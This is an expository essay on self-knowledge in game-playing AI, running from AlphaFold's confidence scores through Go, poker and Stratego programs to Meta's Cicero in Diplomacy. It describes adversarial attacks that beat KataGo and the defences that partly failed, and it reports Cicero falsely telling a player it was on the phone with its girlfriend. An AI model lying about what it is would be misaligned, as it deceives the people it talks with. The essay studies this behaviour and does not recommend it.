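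The correlation of 0.76 was measured across different proteins, some much harder than others, so it is not conclusive. Ranking several structures of the same protein is a better test because it holds difficulty constant. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* reports results for 12 proteins from CASP16, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The structures that AlphaFold3 ranked first averaged 0.838, while the best of its top five averaged 0.870. AlphaFold3 often produced a better structure than the one it ranked first. Its failures on fold-switching proteins are also failures to rank structures of the same protein.

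Even a perfect ranking of structures by accuracy might rest on information about the structures and not about AlphaFold, because a program can judge a structure it didn't produce. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) describes a contest for programs that estimate the accuracy of predicted structures, including large pools generated with AlphaFold2.

Still, pLDDT is trained to predict the accuracy of one particular solver. If engineers changed AlphaFold so that it failed on different proteins, the true scores would change, and the small network would have to learn the new ones. pLDDT therefore estimates AlphaFold's own reliability, though the estimate may be based largely on the difficulty of the protein. To find out how much of it is specific to AlphaFold, researchers could test whether pLDDT is equally good at predicting the errors of a second model with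 different weaknesses.

### A Go program that is sure it is winning

KataGo's network also estimates the probability of winning from every position. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found positions where this estimate is badly wrong by training a second program to beat KataGo. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones that searched more. It learned only from its own moves. To look ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required no access to the numbers inside the network.

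The researchers' first attacker beat KataGo by getting it to end the game too early. When they restricted when KataGo could pass, that attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another attacker against the protected version, with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It beat the ordinary version too, at every level of search they tried.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
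|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. Often the estimate drops only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group.

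People can use the same trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server. He won even when he gave the program nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs this way.

Like AlphaZero, KataGo looks ahead with its own network, so its search does contain one kind of accurate information about KataGo, which is what it would probably play next. This information didn't help, because the same network also misevaluated the positions those moves led to.

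### Why self-play can hide a weakness

Self-play can leave such a flaw in place because the opponent that would have to exploit it is a copy of the same network. Suppose White has a ring-shaped group that Black could capture, but the network gives White a 99% chance of winning. The same network chooses Black's moves, so Black is unlikely to attack a group that the network evaluates as safe. Black plays elsewhere, White wins, and training pushes the estimate closer to 100%.

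It is hard to measure how often this happens in Go because nobody can calculate the correct result for most positions. Kong, Ram and Yu (*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, 2026) instead used Connect Four and Chomp, where a solver can calculate the correct result. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top left square loses. They trained small AlphaZero-style programs by self-play and compared the programs' moves with the solver's.

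In 60 games of Connect Four, the programs chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time but never played a whole game without a mistake. Some of these mistakes may not have changed the result, because a move that wins more slowly or loses more quickly than necessary also counts as a mistake. The Chomp results are clearer. On square boards, a simple winning method is to leave two arms of equal length and then copy the opponent's moves from one arm to the other. In sample games on these boards, the program played every winning move correctly. Rectangular boards have no such shortcut, and the programs got the opening move wrong in all 120 games there.

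Kong and colleagues also counted how often players failed to exploit an opponent's mistake. In Connect Four, 814 of the positions were lost for the player to move, meaning that a perfect opponent would win. That player still won from 117 of them, or about 14%, because the opponent didn't take advantage. In training, every such game teaches the network to rate a lost position as good.

When the researchers added the solver's best moves to the training data, the programs played all 60 games on the 10 × 11 Chomp board perfectly, but they chose a best move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions on that board. They still never played a perfect game of Connect Four. Adding the solver's moves didn't always reduce the number of unpunished mistakes, so those mistakes can't be the whole explanation. The programs were also tiny compared with KataGo, with at most 14,000 training games per run.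 The study shows that self-play can reward errors, but not how often it does so in a superhuman program.

### How far the defences helped

KataGo's developer responded to the attack by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with ring-shaped groups. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win, losing all 50 games against a version that ran only 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the attacker used a slightly different form of the attack to win 47% of its games against the same network running 4,096 simulations per move.

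Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two defences of their own. A new attacker won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations, again by capturing a ring. Another beat the December 2023 network 91% of the time at 512 simulations without using a ring. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing.

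Their second defence was to train KataGo against the latest attacker, then train the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo, won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made KataGo harder to beat when it searched more.

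For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained it from scratch on its own games until it played at about the level of top professionals. An attacker beat it 78% of the time at 65,536 simulations. Since the weakness remained after the change of network, they consider self-play a likely cause. Their experiments don't cover the new type of network that KataGo released in July 2026.

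### Self-knowledge or better opponents

KataGo might have avoided these defeats if it had represented its own weakness, or it may only have needed more varied opponents. The defence results favour the second explanation, although not decisively. Training against a known attack nearly always stopped that attack, even though it gave KataGo only more examples of a certain kind of position and no information about itself. Wang and colleagues also found that the defence changed the network's internal activity in much the same way as breaking the ring with a single stone, which suggests that the network had learned to read the board differently.

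But after nine rounds of training against new opponents, KataGo still couldn't withstand the next one. To a human player, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned particular rings without learning the general rule, which amateurs pick up easily. That rule is about Go, and a player can apply it without knowing their own weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, or using methods that aim for equilibrium play, which has protected poker programs against exploitation.

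None of these studies gave a Go program a model of its own weaknesses, so they can't rule out that one would help. But a program would have trouble learning such a model from self-play. AlphaFold could learn to predict its errors because laboratories supplied the correct structures. If KataGo tried to learn the same thing from games against itself, its rings would mostly survive, and it would learn to be confident that they were safe even when a different opponent could capture them. It would first need opponents that could capture the rings, and games against those opponents could correct its estimate of the position directly.

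An error estimate could still be useful for weaknesses that training fails to remove. KataGo evaluates the critical positions more accurately when it searches more, so a warning that it tends to misjudge a certain kind of position could trigger a longer search. It could also avoid such positions, as a chess player who is bad at endgames might avoid exchanging queens. However, the warning would have to cover attacks that KataGo had not yet encountered, and the defences fell short against those.

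## Poker and other games of hidden information

The equilibrium methods that Tseng and colleagues suggested for KataGo have worked well in poker. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, if the players alternate seats.

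Poker is also a harder test for the necessity claim than Go. Each player's cards are hidden, so opponents have to infer them from the player's bets, and the value of a bet depends on the player's own habits.

### Why one hand depends on the others

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the river, the last betting round in Texas hold'em. The caller has a medium hand, and the bettor has either a strong hand that beats it or a weak one that loses to it. The bettor can bet 100 chips or check, which means declining to bet. After a check, the players compare cards to decide who wins the pot. If the bettor bets, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet.

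Let q be the share of bets that are bluffs. A caller risks 100 chips to win 200, the pot plus the bet, so a call wins on average

200q − 100(1 − q) = 300q − 100

Calling has an expected gain of zero when one bet in three is a bluff (q = 1/3), so the caller is indifferent between calling and folding. The caller should always fold if the bettor bluffs less often than this, and always call if the bettor bluffs more often.

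The caller's side works the same way. Let c be the probability of a call. A bluff wins the pot of 100 if the caller folds and loses the bet of 100 if the caller calls, so it wins on average

100(1 − c) − 100c = 100 − 200c

With a pot of 100 and a bet of 100, a bluff breaks even on average when the caller calls half the time. If the caller calls less often, it is profitable to bluff with every weak hand, and if the caller calls more often, every bluff loses money on average. In general, for a pot P and a bet B, the share of bets that are bluffs should be B / (P + 2B), and the probability of a call should be P / (P + B). A bet of 50 into the same pot should therefore be a bluff one time in four, and the caller should call two times in three.

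Now suppose the bettor could hold any of 20 strong hands and 20 weak ones, all equally likely, and always bets the strong ones.

| Weak hands the bettor bluffs with | Caller's best reply | Bettor's average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | Always fold | 50 |
| 10 of 20 | Folding and calling are equally good | 75 |
| 20 of 20 | Always call | 50 |

How often a bettor should bluff with a weak hand depends on what she would have done with strong hands she doesn't hold. If she would bet 10 strong hands, for example, she should bluff with 5 weak ones. In chess, the best move in one position doesn't depend on what the player would have done in another.

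A player's *range* is the probability distribution over the hands that the player could hold, given how that player has acted. If r(h) is the probability of hand h before an action a, and π(a | h) is the probability that the player takes that action with that hand, Bayes' rule gives the new range:

r′(h) = r(h) · π(a | h) / Σ r(k) · π(a | k)

where the sum covers every hand k. In the example, strong hands start with a total probability of 1/2. If the bettor uses the best strategy, a bet raises this to 2/3, while a check reduces it to zero. Both results depend on the bettor's policy for every hand and not on the cards she actually has.

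### How DeepStack works out a bet

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program for heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which each player holds two private cards and can bet any amount up to a fixed total. The game has more than 10^160 decision points. Earlier programs worked out a complete strategy in advance for a simplified game with about 10^14 situations and translated between that game and the real one. DeepStack instead works out its strategy during play, for the situation it has reached.

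The difficulty is that the right strategy from here on depends on how the program would have played until now with hands it doesn't hold. DeepStack doesn't store its earlier strategy. Instead, it keeps two lists of numbers:

- Its own range.
- The opponent's *counterfactual values*. The counterfactual value of a hand is the amount its holder would expect to win from this point on if she had reached it with that hand. DeepStack keeps one for every hand the opponent could have.

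The values limit how much a new strategy may let the opponent win. In the river example, the caller's medium hand is worth 25 before the bettor acts. The bettor checks a quarter of the time, and the caller then wins the 100 in the pot. After a bet, the caller wins nothing on average. If the bettor forgot this strategy, she could look for a new one that gives the caller no more than 25. Never bluffing and always bluffing would each give the caller 50, so the limit rules out both.

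When it has to act, DeepStack goes through the following steps:

1. It builds a tree of possible continuations. To save time, the tree contains only folding, calling, two or three sizes of bet and betting everything.
2. It looks for an equilibrium in this tree by counterfactual regret minimisation. This method starts with a strategy for both players, works out how well each action would have done with each hand, and shifts probability towards the better actions. After many rounds, the average strategy comes close to an equilibrium.
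3. Where the tree stops, a neural network estimates the counterfactual values. Its input is the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges. These ranges change as the strategies change, so DeepStack has to run the network again in every round.
4. The result is a probability for every action with every hand that DeepStack could hold. It picks an action at random using the probabilities for its actual hand.
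5. It updates its range by Bayes' rule, using the probabilities for all the other hands too. It replaces the opponent's counterfactual values with those it has just calculated for the action it chose, and discards the strategy.

When a new public card appears, DeepStack switches to the values it has already calculated for that card and removes from its range any hands that contain it. When the opponent acts, neither the values nor the range changes. Between moves, DeepStack therefore keeps a probability distribution over its own cards, even though it can see them, but none over the opponent's hidden cards.

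DeepStack would win fewer chips if its estimate of its own range were wrong. Suppose it reached the river with 10 strong hands and 20 weak ones in its range but assumed equal numbers. It would bluff with half of its weak hands, which is 10 instead of the correct 5. Half its bets would then be bluffs, and an opponent who noticed could call every time, reducing DeepStack's average winnings from 50 chips to about 33.

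Moravčík and colleagues prove a limit on how much more DeepStack's method can lose to a perfect opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. The limit is k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the largest error in the network's values, T is the number of solving iterations, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The proof doesn't cover the program that played, because its search trees left out most bet sizes.

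They therefore tested DeepStack against an attacker with full access to its betting probabilities. The attacker calculates the program's range from them and chooses the best reply, assuming that nobody will bet again. It could have beaten three earlier programs, which relied on a simplified game, by more than three big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75 big blinds per hand. The attacker lost to DeepStack, though a more sophisticated one might still find a weakness.

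### Public belief states

AlphaZero's search assumes that every position has a value of its own. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows how this fails when information is hidden, because the value of each choice depends on how often the player makes it. In the paper's version of rock-paper-scissors, the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. The best policy is to choose rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. If both players follow it, every choice is worth zero on average. A program that looked one move ahead would therefore have no basis for preferring these proportions to choosing rock every time, which an opponent would soon learn to beat with paper.

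One way to handle hidden information is to change what counts as a position. Suppose each player in a simple game receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for each possible card, which takes 3 × 52 = 156 numbers. The referee looks at the player's real card and picks an action at random with the announced probabilities. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each player is to hold each card.

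The two games are strategically the same, but the second has no private information. Its position consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Brown and colleagues call this a *public belief state*, meaning the probability distribution over the hidden facts. Every player could derive this distribution from the public events and the players' policies.

The policies have to be included because the public events don't determine the probabilities. Suppose that, in separate hands, two players each bet 100 chips into a pot of 100 on the river. A third of the first player's bets are bluffs, and the second player never bluffs. Even if the public cards and the bet are the same, calling is worth zero on average against the first player and loses 100 chips against the second. Once the state includes the beliefs, it has a single value in any game where two players compete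 for a fixed total, just as a chess position does.

This assumes that everyone knows everyone's policy, although players don't announce their policies in a real game. Brown and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that an opponent who played long enough would work the policy out. A program that plans for such an opponent can't be exploited by one who knows less, although it may win less than it could from a weak player.

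The program ReBeL learns from self-play in this larger game. It looks a limited distance ahead from a public belief state, uses a network to estimate values where it stops, finds an approximate equilibrium, and trains the network on the result. It then moves to one of the states where it stopped and repeats the process. In a game such as chess, where nothing is hidden, the public belief state is just the position, and ReBeL works much like AlphaZero.

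### The matches against professionals

In 2015, the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizable margin. In late 2016, DeepStack played 33 professionals and won by 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands. Only 11 of them finished the requested 3,000 hands. After a statistical correction for luck, DeepStack was clearly ahead of ten of the 11, but its lead over the last was too small to rule out chance.

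Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University, and in January 2017 it beat four specialists in two-player poker. It used a simplified version of the game for the early part of each hand and computed a new strategy only near the end. The same researchers built Pluribus, which beat elite players in 2019 in games with more than two players, where equilibrium play no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Its search assumes that each player will choose one of several ready-made strategies for the rest of the hand. ReBeL then beat a top professional in two-player poker, using much less built-in knowledge of the game than the earlier programs.

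### Obscuro and the positions it knows to be false

Public belief states are practical in hold'em because each player has only 1,326 possible hands. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares that their pieces can move to. To build a public belief state, a program would have to start with the positions consistent with its own observations, add those consistent with what the opponent might have seen in any of them, and so on, alternating between the two players. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, calculate that this set can contain 10^18 positions.

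Their program, Obscuro, never builds it. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, which averaged about 17,000 in a sample of games. It also keeps the search tree from its last move, with the strategies it calculated for both players. On each turn, it works with a few hundred of the possible positions and adds those from the old tree that the opponent might consider possible. It ignores everything further along the chain, some of which may matter, so in theory it can make mistakes.

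The added positions include many that Obscuro knows to be false, because it can see its own pieces. They serve the same purpose as the hands that DeepStack doesn't hold. Obscuro works out what it would do in them and weights the positions that the opponent can't tell apart by how likely its own earlier strategy was to lead to each. This partial range covers only the opponent's most relevant doubts. The previous program kept its old strategy in the false positions instead of recalculating it. Obscuro scored 58% over 1,000 games against a version of itself that had this restriction but was otherwise identical.

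In one game, Obscuro used its bishop to capture on a defended square. The opponent's queen could have taken the bishop, and Obscuro's queen wasn't in position to recapture, but the opponent couldn't see that. The bluff is credible only if Obscuro would also make the capture when its queen does protect the bishop, so it has to consider a position that its own view of the board rules out.

In 2024, Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16 games to 4 while running on an ordinary desktop computer. It also won 97 of 100 games against other people and scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program.

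### Ataraxos and its view of its own pieces

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes Ataraxos, which uses a separate belief network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements from this network. It plays out each candidate move in each arrangement, using its own move network for both sides, and increases the probability of the moves that did well.

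Ataraxos doesn't calculate a range for its own pieces, but its networks receive some information about how those pieces look to the opponent. One set of inputs marks the pieces the opponent hasn't yet identified. Another gives the probability that the opponent would assign to each type of piece on each square if Ataraxos had arranged and moved its pieces at random. For example, a piece that has moved can't be a bomb, because bombs never move. These probabilities reflect what the opponent can exclude under the rules, and would be the same for any player who had made the same moves. A range would also include what the opponent could learn from Ataraxos's habits.

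Those habits do enter the search, but as a model of the opponent. The belief network learned from games Ataraxos played against itself, so it predicts the pieces Ataraxos would probably have if it were the opponent. Against a fixed opponent, Ataraxos was rated 2095 without search, 2148 with search that assumed the opponent had played at random, and 2218 with search that used the belief network. The last two results have overlapping margins of error, so the benefit of the belief network is uncertain.

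The search also penalizes departing too far from the move network's probabilities. When the researchers removed this penalty, the rating dropped to 1733, well below that of the move network alone. They think the search then exploits peculiarities of the move network that other opponents don't share. The balance between honest moves and bluffs thus seems to come mostly from training, and the search only adjusts it.

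Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer could study the program between games over three weeks and knew it would not adapt to him. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, the network won matches against three of the top four players without search or a belief network. It beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21 with 3 draws, and with search it won by 31 to 14 with 5 draws.

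### A superhuman player without a range

Generals.io is an online game in which two armies spread across a grid, each trying to capture the other's general. Players see only their own squares and the ones next to them, along with both sides' total land and army. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained by plain self-play, always against its current version and only on wins and losses. During a game, the network runs once per turn to choose a move, without a range, a separate belief network or search.

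The inputs include a memory of what the agent has seen. One input may also show what the opponent could have seen. Straka and colleagues describe it in one place as a record of the squares around every visible enemy square, which the enemy can see from there, and in another as a record of where enemy units have appeared. Under either description, it contains nothing about the agent's policy.

The agent may have learned something like a belief about the opponent. After the armies had met but before the agent had found the enemy general, one of the network's attention heads focused on the correct three-by-three block in 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. The researchers did not test whether the agent uses this information, which concerns the opponent's secret rather than the agent's own.

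Over two months, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly rankings. It also beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

The Generals.io result shows that a program can be superhuman in a game of hidden information without an explicit range. It is weaker evidence about bluffing, because an agent can win by managing its army well even if it hides its general badly. The Barrage results are more convincing evidence about bluffing, which is a large part of that game. But neither result shows that these networks would withstand an opponent trained to beat them, and KataGo lost to such an opponent.

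Self-play can produce good bluffing frequencies without a range. If a network bluffs too often, the copy it plays against learns to call, the bluffs begin to lose, and training makes them rarer. The trained network contains the resulting frequencies, so it doesn't need to work them out during a game.

A program that stores a complete strategy only has to look up the action probabilities for its hand. In 2015, Cepheus essentially solved a form of two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has just under 10^14 decision points. Finding an equilibrium for the whole game is a closed problem, because the rules determine which strategies are equilibria and no fact about the solver affects them. DeepStack solves the game one piece at a time and throws away the earlier pieces, so it needs a range to preserve the information that the next piece depends on.

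### What kind of self-model a range is

A range fits one of the five kinds of self-model, the solver's policy as others see it. DeepStack's range is what an observer who knew its policy could infer about its cards. The professionals it played didn't know its policy, so their beliefs were probably different. But the range is exact in a way that a person's self-knowledge rarely is, because DeepStack calculates it from the same probabilities it uses to choose its actions.

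DeepStack also uses this information, and the river example shows that it would play worse if the information were wrong. This is a stronger case than AlphaFold's confidence score, which engineers could delete without changing the positions a trained network predicts.

It is less clear whether the range identifies DeepStack in particular. The range depends on DeepStack's policy as well as on the game, because another player who had made the same bets with different habits would have a different range. In chess, by contrast, the record that White's king has moved would be the same whoever had moved it. However, DeepStack's range would be just as accurate for any other player with the same policy, as is true of the values that AlphaZero learns from self-play.

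The calculation also treats the two players alike. A public belief state contains one set of probabilities for each player, and ReBeL updates both by the same rule. DeepStack keeps its own range and the opponent's values between moves, but only because it is choosing for one seat. The same method would work from the other seat. Neither program needs to represent that either player is a computer.

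Poker is therefore evidence against the idea that AlphaZero lacks a richer self-model only because it is narrow. DeepStack is also narrow, yet it needs to represent its own policy because that policy affects the value of its bets. But this supports only a limited version of the necessity claim, since a program with enough memory or training can instead play from a strategy computed in advance.

A range also leaves out anything about the player that doesn't appear in the bets. For example, a person may reveal a difficult hand by taking longer to decide. DeepStack avoids this without representing its own decision time, because it does the same calculation for all its possible hands before it looks up the one it holds.

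## Diplomacy and negotiation with other players

Diplomacy is a board game in which, unlike in poker, it is close to impossible to win without another player's help. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War, and a player who holds 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins. On each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, without binding promises, then write down their orders and reveal them all at once. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water, or support another unit, even one that belongs to another player. A single unit can't dislodge a single defender, so most conquests need support, and players spend much of the negotiation arranging it.

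If nobody wins outright, a player with C supply centres scores C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. Seven equally good players would average 1/7, or 14.3%. Researchers have studied a version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves.

### Why self-play is not enough

An equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent in two-player poker, but not in Diplomacy, where players who cooperate also have to agree on how to do it. Suppose France and Germany each have an army next to a province that one enemy army defends. They take the province if one attacks and the other supports the attack, but fail if both attack or both support. "France attacks" and "Germany attacks" are both equilibria, since neither player gains by changing its move alone. A program that trains against copies of itself might learn that France always attacks.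 If it then plays France alongside a German player who always attacks, they fail to take the province.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play, without messages or human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, the researchers tested one DORA against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games, and then one SearchBot against six copies of DORA. They also trained DORA a second time from a different random start.

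| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, run 1 | DORA, run 2 | 7.5% |
| DORA, run 2 | DORA, run 1 | 3.2% |

Every score is below 14.3%. The last two rows are the most informative because the two runs used the same method and still could not play together. DORA predicts other players' orders with the same network that proposes its own, so its predictions reflect its own habits. They are accurate when it plays with copies of itself, but with unfamiliar players it predicts cooperation that doesn't happen.

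### The piKL rule

To cooperate with people, a program has to predict what they will do. A network trained to imitate human games can predict this roughly, but it tends to play worse than the people it learned from. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced a rule called piKL, which corrects the imitation by assuming that people are also trying to win.

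Let τ(a) be the probability that the imitation network gives to action a. This is the *anchor policy*. Let Q(a) be the expected value of the action, given what the program currently predicts for everyone else. piKL assumes that each player wants the policy π that maximises

expected value − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if π equals τ and grows as the two move apart. The number λ sets the strength of the anchor. The solution is

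π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

The rule multiplies each anchor probability by an exponential of the action's value, then scales the products so that they add up to 1. A change in one player's policy affects the values for the others, so the program repeats the calculation many times for every player and averages the results.

Suppose that in some position people hold 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and that holding is worth 0.10 and attacking 0.20.

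| λ | Predicted chance of holding | Predicted chance of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.01 | Under 1% | Over 99% |

As λ decreases, the program goes from playing almost exactly like the imitation network to choosing moves only to win. In tests on human games without messages, a program with λ = 0.1 predicted people's moves as accurately as the imitation network and played much better than the network did.

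Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built the rule into self-play. On most turns, their program Diplodocus predicts play as if every player, itself included, drew λ at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. It then chooses its own orders with λ fixed at 0.0001, so it departs from human habits whenever that improves its expected result. The calculation accounts for the other players not knowing this.

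DeepStack's range is computed on the assumption that the opponent knows its policy, whereas Diplodocus represents what other players expect it to do separately from what it will do. This is a minimal self-model, because the expectation is a guess about players in general and the program's own λ is a constant its designers chose.

Four programs played in a tournament of 200 games, with one program and six people in each game. Two versions of Diplodocus came first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd with 13%. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is clear.

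### How Cicero plans and talks

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), describe Cicero, Meta's program for the full game with negotiation. It joins a planner to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on 40,408 online games containing almost 13 million messages. Cicero updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message. To send one, it goes through the following steps:

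1. It predicts every other player's orders. For each opponent, it calculates anchor policies for the two of them from the board, the recent moves and their shared conversation, and then applies piKL. It works in pairs because conversations are private. If Cicero is planning an attack on England with Germany, its prediction for England must not assume that England has read the messages to Germany.
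2. It chooses its own orders. These maximise u(a) + λ log τ(a), where u(a) is the value of action a against the predicted orders and λ is 0.003. This λ is smaller than the one for other players, so Cicero has more freedom to depart from what a person would do.
3. It chooses orders for the player it is writing to. Among those that the player is likely to accept, it takes the ones that are best for Cicero. Both sets of orders together are the *intent* of the message. An imitation network fills in the intent for later turns.
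4. The language model writes candidate messages from the intent, the board and the conversation. If Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, for example, the message may ask for that support.
5. Filters reject bad candidates. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, and another filter removes messages that conflict with the intent. A further one recalculates how all the players would act after the message, and rejects it if Cicero's planned orders would then be worth less.

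When the negotiation ends, Cicero submits its latest plan.

Training the language model to relate messages to intents required human messages labeled with the orders the players intended. Players' final orders were a poor guide to those intentions, because people lie and change their plans. The researchers therefore trained a separate model on exchanges that looked truthful, and used it to predict, for each message, what both players would have done if the conversation had ended there. On a small test set, 97% of the resulting labels matched the content of the messages, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

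In one example, Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that the English fleet will withdraw, and pulls its own fleet back. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England demands that France also abandon two provinces, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because moving them would leave France too vulnerable.

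### Where the program appears in its own plans

The language model writes messages using the intent, which contains information about Cicero's own future actions. Given three different plans for the same position, the model wrote three different sets of messages. Experts rated messages from 126 positions and judged 93% of the messages consistent with Cicero's plan. When the model could see the board but not the intent, they judged 83% consistent.

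Cicero also represents how others see it. When it predicts what an opponent will do, it calculates what that opponent can expect from Cicero after their conversation, and its last filter estimates how players would react to a message before Cicero sends it. But the anchor policy for Cicero's own seat comes from human games and describes what a person would probably do there. Cicero therefore works out its reputation roughly as if the other players thought it was human, as they did in its first matches.

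Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy against 82 people between August and October 2022, in an online league that gave players five minutes to negotiate each turn. Its opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the human players. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five, which is strong by human standards but not superhuman.

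The format probably helped Cicero. A commentary in Communications of the ACM notes that five-minute turns favour computers, and *On the Diplomacy AI* points out that a program can send detailed answers to six people at once. The same post says anonymity also helped, because Cicero will work with a player who has just betrayed it if doing so is to its advantage, and people who knew this would have less reason to stay loyal.

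### Tactics or talk

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero with players who knew it was in the game. They ran 24 games with two to four people each, 69 in all, and filled the remaining seats with copies of Cicero. Before each negotiation, people entered their planned orders, and they marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they suspected were lies.

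A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, from which the researchers infer superhuman strategy. The win count somewhat overstates Cicero's advantage, because it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat were equally likely to win. However, people had the advantage of playing France, the easiest power, in 14 of the games. Cicero also ended with more supply centres than people did when playing the same power. The gap was large for Austria, at 7.9 to 1.0, and small for Italy, at 4.1 to 3.9.

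Cicero persuaded people less often than they persuaded each other, succeeding in 10.9% of its attempts compared with 21.1% of theirs. An attempt counted as successful if the other player submitted a suggested order that they had not been planning.

They also had Cicero play 180 games against itself, in which three copies could send messages and four were silent. In some games the three wrote normally, in others only messages about moves got through, and in the rest the program replaced their messages with random ones from old games. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the most useful kind of message added only 0.2 compared with random ones, with a margin of error that included zero. Copies of Cicero may have less to gain from talking, because they already expect similar moves from one another. Still, these results and the persuasion figures make it likely that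 Cicero wins mainly through tactics. The intent behind each message, which is Cicero's most detailed self-model, makes its messages more consistent with its play but may therefore contribute little to its victories.

### A girlfriend on the phone

Cicero's servers once failed for ten minutes during a game. When the program came back, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, call this a bald-faced lie that may have made the player trust Cicero more.

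This answer is unsurprising given Cicero's design. The language model had learned from messages between people, who have phones and girlfriends. Its input included the conversation, the board, the planned orders and the time since the last message, but nothing about servers or being a program. The filter that compares messages with the planned orders could not catch the error, because a claim about a phone call doesn't contradict any order to a fleet. Cicero had no true account of what it was, even though it could calculate how England would respond to a message it had not yet sent.

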